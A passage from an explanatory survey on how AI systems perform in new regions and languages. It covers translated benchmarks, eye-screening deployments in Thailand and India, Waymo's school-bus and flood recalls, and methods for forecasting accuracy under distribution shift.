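The direction of the error also varies. In the agent exercise, two model graders disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human annotators. The grader in the first exercise overlooked refusals that did not come at the beginning of a response. This was a problem in Farsi, where the models often explained themselves before declining because speakers may consider a blunt refusal impolite. A developer who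 wants to use a model grader in a new language therefore needs some human grades in that language first.

Epstein avoided model graders by requiring answers to match a key exactly, but this created other errors. The scoring rejected "the entire limb" because the key had an underscore between the last two words. Another key gave an outdated rule on preventing repeat attacks of rheumatic fever, so 19 models that gave the current rule lost the mark until Epstein corrected the key. One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and nobody has independently reviewed them.

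### What translation does to a test

Most multilingual tests are translated from English, and translation can introduce difficulties unrelated to the model. *Global PIQA* dropped a question about sugar because at least 25 of its languages use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve". Translators of the agent tests sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail.

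A translated prompt can also stop testing what its author intended. One prompt in the safety exercise was meant to get the models to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotator judged replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so reproducing the poem was not a violation.

Translation quality seems to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge in 31 languages, compared human and machine translations of its questions. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, although some models gained more than 10 points in particular languages. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the same order).

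Even a perfectly translated test still covers what its original author chose to test. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on translations of MMLU, a widely used American test of academic knowledge, and on tests written in Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was as high as 0.89 for tests based on school and professional exams, but only 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden. Ignoring ties, the translated and local tests put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order in the first case and 75% in the second, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

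The models also differed greatly in size, and large models tend to do better on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether scores on the translated tests still helped predict scores on the local ones after controlling for size and general skill in the language. They clearly did in four of seven comparisons. They made no significant difference for the test of Swedish facts, but that was the only test without multiple-choice answers, which may be part of the reason.

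### Whether English results predict the rest

English scores often predict which models will score best on tests in other languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) compared three downloadable models, each in two versions. Scores on a translated mathematics competition had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on a similar competition in English. For INCLUDE, a collection of exam questions written in many languages, the correlation with an English knowledge test was 0.83. Most of the mistakes one model made on INCLUDE came from not knowing the relevant facts, and few came from misunderstanding the question.

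Neither multilingual test predicted which models people preferred. The correlations with users' ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare models' replies, were −0.09 for the mathematics test and −0.26 for INCLUDE, though both figures are very uncertain because they come from only six model versions. A different test, in which the models translated a text into another language and back, had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. Mathematics and factual recall apparently carry over from English to other languages much better than writing ability does.

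Other studies also found that local tests predict local opinion better:

| Language | Test | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | Basque tests, average | Above 0.80 |
| Basque | English tests, average | Positive, not significant |
| Chinese | Chinese exam questions | 0.68 |
| Chinese | Translated MMLU | 0.47 and 0.49 |

The Basque figures come from *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) and the Chinese ones from *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025). In the Basque study, scores on some English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations with people's rankings, because models that improved in Basque got worse in the other languages.

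A developer with no local test can at least check how well the model translates. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) reports median correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 between translation quality and scores on three benchmarks. This check would have given good warning of failures in a language like Ekpeye, but it would not have caught the models' mistake about the Australian vaccine rule, which they made in fluent English.

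Much less is known about whether safety in English predicts safety elsewhere. Each of the network's exercises tested only two models, too few for a useful correlation. One agent did better than the other in all nine languages, so testing in English alone would have identified the safer one, but it would not have shown how much either agent's pass rate would change in Hindi or Korean.

Newer models have become more competent in many places, but not uniformly. *Global PIQA* found that at least one model reached 90% on the translated questions in all but six languages, and on the local questions in all but 12. On Epstein's Australian questions, Moonshot's Kimi rose from 61.8% in version K2.6 to 78.1% in K3, while Alibaba's Qwen Max fell from 64.7% in version 3.7 to 57.4% in 3.8. This drop may be chance, but a developer cannot assume that an update will improve a model's knowledge of a particular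 country. The refusal and bias rates are all for models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether safeguards have since become more even across languages.

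## Reports from systems put to work in new places

Tests on stored records or prepared questions show how a model responds to those inputs. A clinic or taxi company that uses the model also relies on cameras, internet connections, staff and procedures, any of which can fail. So when a system does badly in a new place, the learned behaviour may not be the cause.

In a model failure, the system has learned something that was right in its old surroundings but is wrong in the new ones. In a workflow failure, the cause is the people, equipment or procedures around the model. In an exposure failure, the behaviour was wrong everywhere, but its trigger is so rare that nobody noticed until the system was much more widely used. A developer who confuses these may fix the wrong thing, for example by collecting local training data when a clinic needs better lighting.

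### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that nurses typically sent normal-looking photos in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Google had a model that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

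Google and Thai doctors had already tested the model on stored photos from 7,517 patients in the national screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) report that the model caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the programme's own graders caught 73%. For those figures, the team assumed that the model and the grader were right whenever they agreed on a mild or normal result. When the team corrected for this, the figures fell to 86% and 61%.

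The test excluded 4,595 of 29,943 photos (about 15%), every one that the model or the local grader marked as unusable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warned that this may have made the model look better than it was, and they asked for a study of image quality in live use.

Beede's team then spent eight months visiting 11 clinics in two provinces, watching nurses use the model and interviewing them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the model rejected more than a fifth of the photos. Google had designed it to reject poor images, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected photos had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The model also ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused delays. One nurse said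 the clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours.

These were mostly workflow failures, since the model worked as intended when it rejected a dark photo. In the earlier study, outside specialists reviewed a sample of photos on which the model and the local grader disagreed about usability, and they agreed with the model 71% of the time, so it was not simply too strict. But referring everyone with a rejected photo was a choice about procedure, and the researchers changed it. Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected photos and the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

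*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported the model's accuracy on live patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, probably in the trial that Beede's team worked alongside. The model caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the same photos, and both cleared about 95% of the other patients. The model's ability to recognise disease had therefore carried over well to Thailand, at least on usable photos, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed what went wrong in the clinics.

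Google's partners in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have since screened more than 600,000 people with the same system. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample from 45 sites.

| Test | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unusable photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored photos, Thailand | 7,517 | 97% | 96% | 15% (rejected by model or grader) |
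| Live screening, Thailand | 7,651 | 91% | 95% | Over 20% (from the reporting on Beede's fieldwork) |
| Live screening, India | 4,537 | 97% | 96% | 21% |

(The three tests used different definitions of a positive case, so small differences in sensitivity mean little. India was also less of a new region, because some of the training photos came from Indian hospitals.)

The model rejected many photos in India as well as in Thai clinics. It rejected 21% of the Indian photos, while expert graders considered only 13% unusable. For people over 60, the model rejected 33%, perhaps because cataracts and small pupils are more common at that age. Brant and colleagues explain that Google set a strict threshold to keep diagnoses accurate, and that a clinic could in principle have it adjusted.

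Google could have roughly predicted the extra referrals from the stored photos. If 15% of photos are unusable and the programme, as in India, refers anyone with an unusable photo of at least one eye, then between 15% and 30% of patients would be referred for that reason alone, depending on how often both of a patient's eyes are affected. The photos did not show the slow internet connections, so somebody had to visit the clinics or ask the nurses to find out about them.

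Other companies' models may transfer much less well. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several in India and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying passengers in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. On 22 September, one of its driverless cars in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then reviewed footage from its own bus cameras and found 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

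Passing a stopped school bus is illegal in all 50 states, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*. The cars had therefore not met an unfamiliar rule, though the incidents look at first like a model failure in two new cities.

Waymo explained the problem in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features that keep a car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on, which the features had not caused before. All 3,067 driverless vehicles had this defect, wherever they were. A test with a school bus might have found it in any city after the release, but no earlier test would have, even in Austin.

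This explanation may not cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not among them. Some of the cars may also have had trouble recognising the signals. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo mentioned collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". If Austin's buses look different from those in Waymo's older cities, part of the problem could be regional, but no published evidence settles this.

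Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the updated cars were better than human drivers around school buses. In early December the school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. According to School Transportation News, two or three more violations followed.

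A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. This was a workflow failure, although it began with software that could not settle the question on its own. Better training data from Austin might have made the question unnecessary, but so might a rule that the car waits whenever a bus has stopped and the answer is in doubt.

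In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus violations known to the agency happened after the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later violations.

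### Floods, roadworks and rare situations

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, one of the company's newer cities, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed and kept going. The flood swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the behaviour was apparently the same in every city Waymo served. A flood in San Antonio exposed it. This is the clearest exposure failure of these cases. It is also a covariate shift, because deep water on fast roads is more common in some cities than in others.

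Waymo had at least partly foreseen the hazard. On the day of the accident, it imposed additional limits on driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding, so it could evidently identify many of those places in advance. But it seems either not to have known what its cars would do when they reached the water, or not to have acted on that knowledge.

Some arithmetic shows why road tests in a new city rarely reveal such behaviour. If a situation arises at random *r* times per mile on average, the chance of meeting it at least once in *m* miles is

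$$1 - e^{-rm}$$

If a situation arises once in a million miles, a team that drives 50,000 test miles has about a 5% chance of meeting it. Waymo's whole fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it would meet the situation about twice a week. NHTSA reasoned similarly in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file that opened its first investigation. The agency had only one media report, but concluded from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

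Waymo tested its cars on a closed course and had local professionals drive them for tens of thousands of miles before the cars began driving themselves in London with specialists at the wheel. It used the professionals' driving to build a simulated London for training. A simulation can include a flood or a road closure that no driver encountered, but only if somebody thinks to add it.

Driverless cars can also fail in familiar cities. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix, which the company has served for years, drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars either failed to recognise the construction or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway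 driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways in late June. If the same failures had occurred in a city that Waymo had just entered, many people would probably have blamed the move.

### How much local data a new country needs

Some driving behaviour has to change at a border. Drivers in the United States may usually turn right at a red light after stopping, while drivers in Britain have to wait for green. This is a conditional shift, because the same red light requires a different action. A developer can predict it by reading the two countries' traffic laws.

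Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, has published figures on how quickly its model adapts to new countries. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the model drove nearly as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American driving, collected in eight weeks. It learned to turn right on red, merge onto freeways and turn left across oncoming traffic. Training on British, American and German data together improved driving in each country more than training on local data alone.

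EVMagz reports that performance in Japan doubled within a month when 1% of the training data was Japanese. After three months, a model with 2% Japanese data had improved by 275% in Japan and by 150% in the UK.

These figures are hard to turn into a forecast because the reports don't give the starting point. If a car at first needed human help every two miles, a doubling would mean help every four miles, which is still too often to let it drive alone. The percentages of local data can't be converted into hours without the size of the whole collection. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that Wayve used "offroad evaluation", apparently meaning tests away from live traffic, to measure how well the model handled new scenarios. Pass rates on those tests rose as the training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. That is useful evidence about how fast the model learns local habits, but it does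 not show how often the car would make a dangerous mistake.

Wayve has also driven its model in more than 500 cities "zero-shot", which a release about the company from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan defines as driving without first adjusting the model for the city. The model may still have seen some of these cities in training, since its data came from more than 70 countries. In slides on the tour, Simone Fabris of Wayve reports that 14% of the cities did not appear in the training data and 47% appeared only in limited data from partners. Results from the 14% would be the best evidence about driving in unfamiliar cities, but the published figures do not separate them from the rest.

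### What a count of incidents leaves out

An incident report proves that a failure can happen. Showing that it happens more often in a new region also requires knowing how many chances it had to happen there and how often it happened elsewhere.

According to an article in School Transportation News, one in four Waymo cars illegally passed a school bus, compared with one in 263 other vehicles, which makes Waymo's rate per vehicle 65 times as high. This comparison doesn't account for how many stopped buses each vehicle meets. A robotaxi may be on the road for most of the day, while a private car may make two short trips. If each robotaxi met 65 times as many stopped buses as the average car, the two would be equally likely to pass any given bus illegally. The true ratio is unknown, so the comparison could be too harsh on Waymo by a little or a lot. The article also reports that 1% of human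 drivers repeat the offence, while Waymo repeated it 24 times. This treats the entire fleet as one driver, although the first comparison counted every car separately.

Most of the violations came after the software fix, but the fix may still have reduced their rate. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six months after it. Then 60% of them came after the fix, yet the monthly rate halved. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile fell even further. NHTSA has withheld the total number, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. Even so, 30 violations after a fix meant to prevent them would be a good reason to investigate.

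The number of recorded violations also depends on whether anyone checks for them. Austin's school buses have cameras, but the district checked the footage for Waymo cars only after hearing about the incident in Atlanta. An Austin school police official told FOX 7 Austin that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a violation (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). A city without such cameras could have had just as many violations and recorded none. Finding out whether Austin was unusual would require reviewing similar footage from a city that Waymo has served for longer.

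In the January incident, five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, on a wide road with no central divider, so people evidently found it easy to ignore or misread the bus there too. One incident cannot establish a rate, but the district could use the same footage to count every vehicle that met a stopped bus and how many of them were Waymos. It could then compare how often Waymos and other vehicles passed at the same stops and times of day.

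Brant and colleagues had this kind of denominator in India because they sampled patients at random, whether or not anyone had complained, so they could estimate how often the model missed severe disease and how often it rejected a photo.

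## Forecasting accuracy from unlabelled data

A developer deciding whether to release a model often has photos or patient records from the target region but, unlike Brant and colleagues in India, no expert grades or outcomes to go with them. Researchers have proposed many ways to forecast accuracy from such data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods by whether they measure the model's confidence, the distance between the source and target data, or the agreement between several models. Reweighting is older than most of these methods and shows most clearly what they can and cannot do.

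### Reweighting

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of type A inputs and 30% of type B inputs. In the source region, 90% of inputs are type A, so the model's error rate there is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. Unlabelled records show that 40% of inputs in the target region are type A. If the error rate for each type stays the same, the target error rate will be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. This calculation applies the covariate shift formula from the causal theory above to two kinds of input.

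Even when the error rates stay the same, the forecast can be imprecise. With 1,000 labelled source records, the developer has only 100 of type B, so the 30% error rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 20% forecast is uncertain by about 5 points.

Real records have many features and do not fall into two types. Developers therefore usually train a second classifier to tell source records from target records, as Cai and colleagues did, and calculate weights from its output. Records that are rare in the source region but common in the target get very large weights, so a few can determine the whole forecast. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reduces this problem by matching only selected statistics of the target data, such as average age, and otherwise changing the source data as little as possible. Its forecasts of target error were 30% to 70% better than those of earlier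 methods.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Now suppose the model is wrong on 50% of type B inputs in the target region, perhaps because doctors there treat those patients differently. The true error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%, but reweighting still gives 20%. The unlabelled records and the model's outputs look the same in both cases.

Any method that uses only the source data and the target inputs must give the same forecast whether the true error is 20% or 32%, so it will be wrong in at least one case. If the developer knows nothing about type B errors in the target region, the overall error could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. With a million more unlabelled records, the developer could measure the 40/60 mix more precisely, but the range would not narrow.

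*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same argument in a proof about prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. The proof compares two target regions with identical inputs but different outcomes. According to the paper, this does not rule out guarantees if one assumes covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how far the two regions can differ. For example, a developer who can justify a ceiling of 40% on the type B error rate knows that the overall error will be at most 26%.

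This matters more the more often the error rates change. It matters a lot for tables of personal records, because conditional shift is often the main cause of a large loss of accuracy. For example, reweighting would have missed most of the employment model's drop in accuracy in Maryland.

### When only some outcomes are on record

Reweighting also goes wrong if the source outcomes come from an unusual group of people. A hospital knows whether a patient had a heart problem only if a doctor ordered a test for it, and a bank knows whether a borrower repaid only if it approved the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

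Suppose doctors in the source region test 10% of type A patients and 90% of type B patients. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are type A and 100 are type B, so the hospital has outcomes for 90 of each. The model's error on those 180 patients is 17.5%, although its true error in the source region is 7.5%. A developer who reweights the 180 records only for the difference between regions will forecast 28% error in the target region, because type B patients were already overrepresented among those tested. To get the correct figure of 20%, the developer must also divide each record's weight by that patient's chance of being tested.

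Ulichney and Coston make both corrections at once. Let *D* be 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 if not, and let π(*x*) be the chance that a source patient with features *x* has a recorded outcome. Then

$$R^*(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\left[\frac{P^*(x)}{P(x)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(x)} \cdot L(y, h(x))\right]$$

Developers have to estimate both fractions, and mistakes in either one would bias the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore add another model, which predicts the size of the main model's error from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the target patients, then correct that average using the weighted source records. The mistakes in the error predictions and the weights are multiplied together in the final estimate, so if each is off by about 10%, the forecast is off by only about 1%.

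The formula needs two assumptions besides the usual ones of coverage and an unchanged P(*y*|*x*). First, every kind of source patient must have some chance of being tested. Second, among patients with the same recorded features, a doctor's decision to test must be unrelated to the outcome. The second assumption fails if doctors order a test because a patient looks unwell but don't record it, and this can't be checked directly from the source data.

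Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on records from American intensive-care units. They trained a model at a hospital with typical patients and forecast its error at three others. The first had younger patients and more African Americans, the second had more white patients, and the third had older patients and more whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" or unknown. Their main experiment used real patients but simulated the outcomes and who was tested, so they knew the true error. Their estimator was the least biased at all three hospitals. When they also counted random variation, two simpler methods did about as well at one hospital each: correcting only for the change in patients at the first, and correcting only for selective testing at the second. The results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

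The simulation used the same rule to generate outcomes at every hospital, so it contained no conditional shift. In a separate simulation that added conditional shift, every estimator became more biased as the shift grew.

Another experiment used real test results, including BNP, a blood marker of heart strain. For BNP at two of the three hospitals, the model's uncorrected source error was significantly lower than the new estimate, so a developer who relied on the source error might have been too optimistic. But nobody knows the outcomes of the patients who were never tested, so this experiment cannot show which figure was closer to the truth.

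### Accuracy on the line

Instead of studying one model's errors, a developer can look at how many models fare in the same move. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line once the team had rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%:

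$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})$$

With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, for example, a model that is 90% accurate in the source region will be 78% accurate in the target, and one that is 95% accurate will be 87% accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, simple statistical methods and large neural networks fell on the same line. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along that line.

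The table shows how well a line fitted some of the datasets. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| What changed | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, collected again by the same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images, from earlier to later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images with new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
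| iWildCam, new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Only the iWildCam tests use locations held out from training, and they have the weakest linear fits. The pretrained models in these tests also followed a different line from the rest, so a developer would have to know which line a new model would follow.

Drawing the line requires labels from the target region, to measure the accuracy of at least a few models there. After that, the developer can forecast a new model's accuracy in the region without testing it there. Even if nobody has drawn the line, the finding helps somewhat in choosing a model, because wherever the line slopes upward, the most accurate model in the source region should also be the most accurate in the target. The finding does not show whether that model will be good enough.

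Camelyon17, which tests models on slides from a hospital left out of training, showed no useful line. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. In WhyShift, source accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy in a new place. The evidence for the line is therefore strongest for re-collected photos and later satellite images, and weakest for moves to new hospitals and states.

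### Agreement on the line

A developer can check whether two models agree about a photo without knowing the right answer. Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that agreement between neural networks in the source region correlates with their agreement in the target region, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024). If accuracy in the two regions follows the same line as agreement, a developer can estimate that line from unlabelled data.

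For example, suppose two networks give the same answer on 92% of source photos but only 80% of target photos. If the line has a slope of 1, a model with 90% accuracy in the source region would have about 76% in the target. In practice the developer would train several networks and use every pair to estimate the slope.

Agreement between models is a poor guide to accuracy when the models make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement may rise even when predictions are consistently wrong. For example, several pneumonia classifiers that had all learned to recognise which hospital an image came from could agree almost perfectly at a new hospital and all be wrong. The paper proposes comparing the developer's model with a broadly trained foundation model, which is less likely to have learned the same shortcut. This comparison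 generally gave better forecasts than the methods it was tested against.

### When the line slopes the wrong way

Sanyal and colleagues show that models with higher source accuracy can even have lower target accuracy. They used coloured digits like those in the earlier experiment, where colour predicts the answer more reliably in training than in the test. They mislabelled some of the training digits and trained networks until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when few labels were wrong, but had lower target accuracy when many were.

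The same thing happened with satellite images. The team used a version of FMoW in which building or land-use type was artificially linked to region, and randomised each label with a probability of 0.5. Among more than 400 fine-tuned networks, those that had fitted every noisy label showed an inverse relation between source and target accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks had stopped short of memorising the noise.

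A network has to memorise a wrong label from irrelevant details of the particular image, because the features that matter point to the right label. Each memorised wrong label makes the network depend on more such details, which do little harm on familiar data but can lead it to wrong answers when they change together in a new region. In the team's simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

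Noise in half the labels is extreme, so these experiments show that the line can reverse, but not that it often does. But hospital labels can be quite noisy, and hospitals define sepsis and pneumonia differently. Developers can reduce the risk of reversal by stopping training before the model has memorised every example.

Datasets with good lines may also be the wrong ones to learn from. If a dataset shows a strong upward line, models that exploit its shortcuts apparently don't lose accuracy in the test. By Salaudeen's standard for benchmarks, such a dataset is badly specified as a test of robustness, and its line is of little use for predicting accuracy in a region where the shortcuts fail. The line can still be useful for regions that resemble the benchmark, but developers should not treat a long list of datasets with good lines as evidence that their own target region will have one.

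### Confidence thresholds

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, even when the target data is unlabelled. If these confidences were perfectly calibrated, their average would equal the model's accuracy. But neural networks are usually overconfident, so the plain average overestimates it.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple correction that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on labelled source data. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of the source cases exceed, say 0.7, then measures the share of target cases that exceed it. If 75% do, the forecast accuracy on the target data is 75%.

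Li and colleagues' method, MOVAL, uses a separate correction for each predicted class. This matters in medicine because models tend to be too confident in common diagnoses and not confident enough in rare ones, and a single threshold cannot fix both. MOVAL also combines several measures of confidence. To test it, they trained a model to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion on one public dataset, then forecast the model's accuracy on seven datasets from other institutions.

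| Forecasting method | Average error of the forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 20.8 |
| Average confidence, minus the overconfidence seen in the source | 15.3 |
| Average confidence, rescaled to match source accuracy | 11.0 |
| One confidence threshold | 8.3 |
| A separate threshold for each diagnosis | 6.0 |
| MOVAL, combined version | 3.9 |

A forecast that is typically within 4 points would be good enough for many decisions, but the researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, and a developer would have to make that choice without target labels. Accuracy can also be the wrong measure to forecast, since a clinic that wants to know how many cancers the model will miss needs the sensitivity. Across the skin lesions and two sets of altered everyday photos, the combined version's forecasts were off by 3.1 points for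 accuracy, but by 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision (positive predictive value).

Results for outlining organs and lesions on MRI scans were more encouraging. The team scored the model's outline from 0 to 100 by how well it overlapped with an expert's. For heart scans, the forecast of this score was off by 3.4 points on average, compared with 7.1 for the best earlier method. For brain and prostate scans, it was off by 7.7 points, compared with 16.1. Some of the test scans came from other hospitals' scanners, but many were artificially distorted copies.

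Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in equipment. They say it works best when the source and target patients come from similar regions and demographic groups and have similar patterns of disease, and when both sites label cases the same way. These conditions may hold for a new scanner at a nearby hospital, but usually not for a hospital in another country. They also state that nobody can estimate performance from unlabelled data without an assumption linking the model's confidence on source data to its correctness on target data.

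A model's confidence depends only on its input, so a pure conditional shift does not change it. In the type A and type B example, the confidence threshold would give the same forecast whether the type B error rate was 30% or 50%. Confidence can also be misleading when the inputs change, as it was for Lehmann and colleagues' satellite models under heavy cloud.

### Distances between regions

Zhang and colleagues' method, GeoSpOT, can be used before anybody has collected data in the target region. It measures the distance between two regions by optimal transport, which compares two collections of points by pairing them so that the average distance between paired points is as small as possible. If three source points lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line and three target points at 2, 3 and 7, pairing them in order gives distances of 1, 1 and 4. Their average is 2, the smallest possible for these points.

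To compare photos, Zhang and colleagues convert each image into a list of numbers with a pretrained network, then measure how different the lists are. They can also do this for coordinates alone, using GeoCLIP, a network that other researchers trained to match places with photos taken there. Two distant cities can be close on this second measure if their photos look alike. The method can also combine the two distances.

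The table shows how well each distance measure ranked pairs of countries by how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from one to the other. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means a ranking no better than chance.

| Distance based on | Geo-YFCC photos | Geo-YFCC captions | FMoW | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photos or captions | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Coordinates, using GeoCLIP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
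| Both of the above | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Physical distance on the globe | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Coordinates did as well as photos on Geo-YFCC, but GeoCLIP was trained on photos from Flickr, which is also the source of Geo-YFCC. It therefore already had information about what Flickr photos from each place look like. Its good result on FMoW is more impressive, because satellite images are very different from Flickr photos.

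If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.71 means that using the distance to pick the harder of two moves will be right about 76% of the time. With a correlation of 0.34, this falls to about 62%, not much better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues' results do not show whether the correlation in a new dataset will be closer to 0.71 or 0.34.

A ranking like this can help a developer decide where to test first or where to buy training data. Zhang and colleagues tested the second use by choosing one, two or five countries to supply 2,000 training photos for a model to be used in China, Brazil or the United States. Choosing countries by any of their distance measures worked better than choosing at random. For Brazil, the method based on GeoCLIP picked Argentina and Colombia but also France and Portugal. Increasing the number of countries to five improved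 the model for China, made little difference for Brazil and made the model for the United States worse.

Ranking countries by distance is not enough to decide whether a model is safe to release, because the distance does not measure accuracy in percentage points and the model may still do badly in the country with the smallest distance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could use their maps to tell that an American model will transfer reliably to Canada and Australia, but these correlations do not support so strong a claim. The distance is also the same for every task performed on the same photos, so it could not have predicted that, in the driving tests, recognising objects would carry over better than drawing boxes around them.

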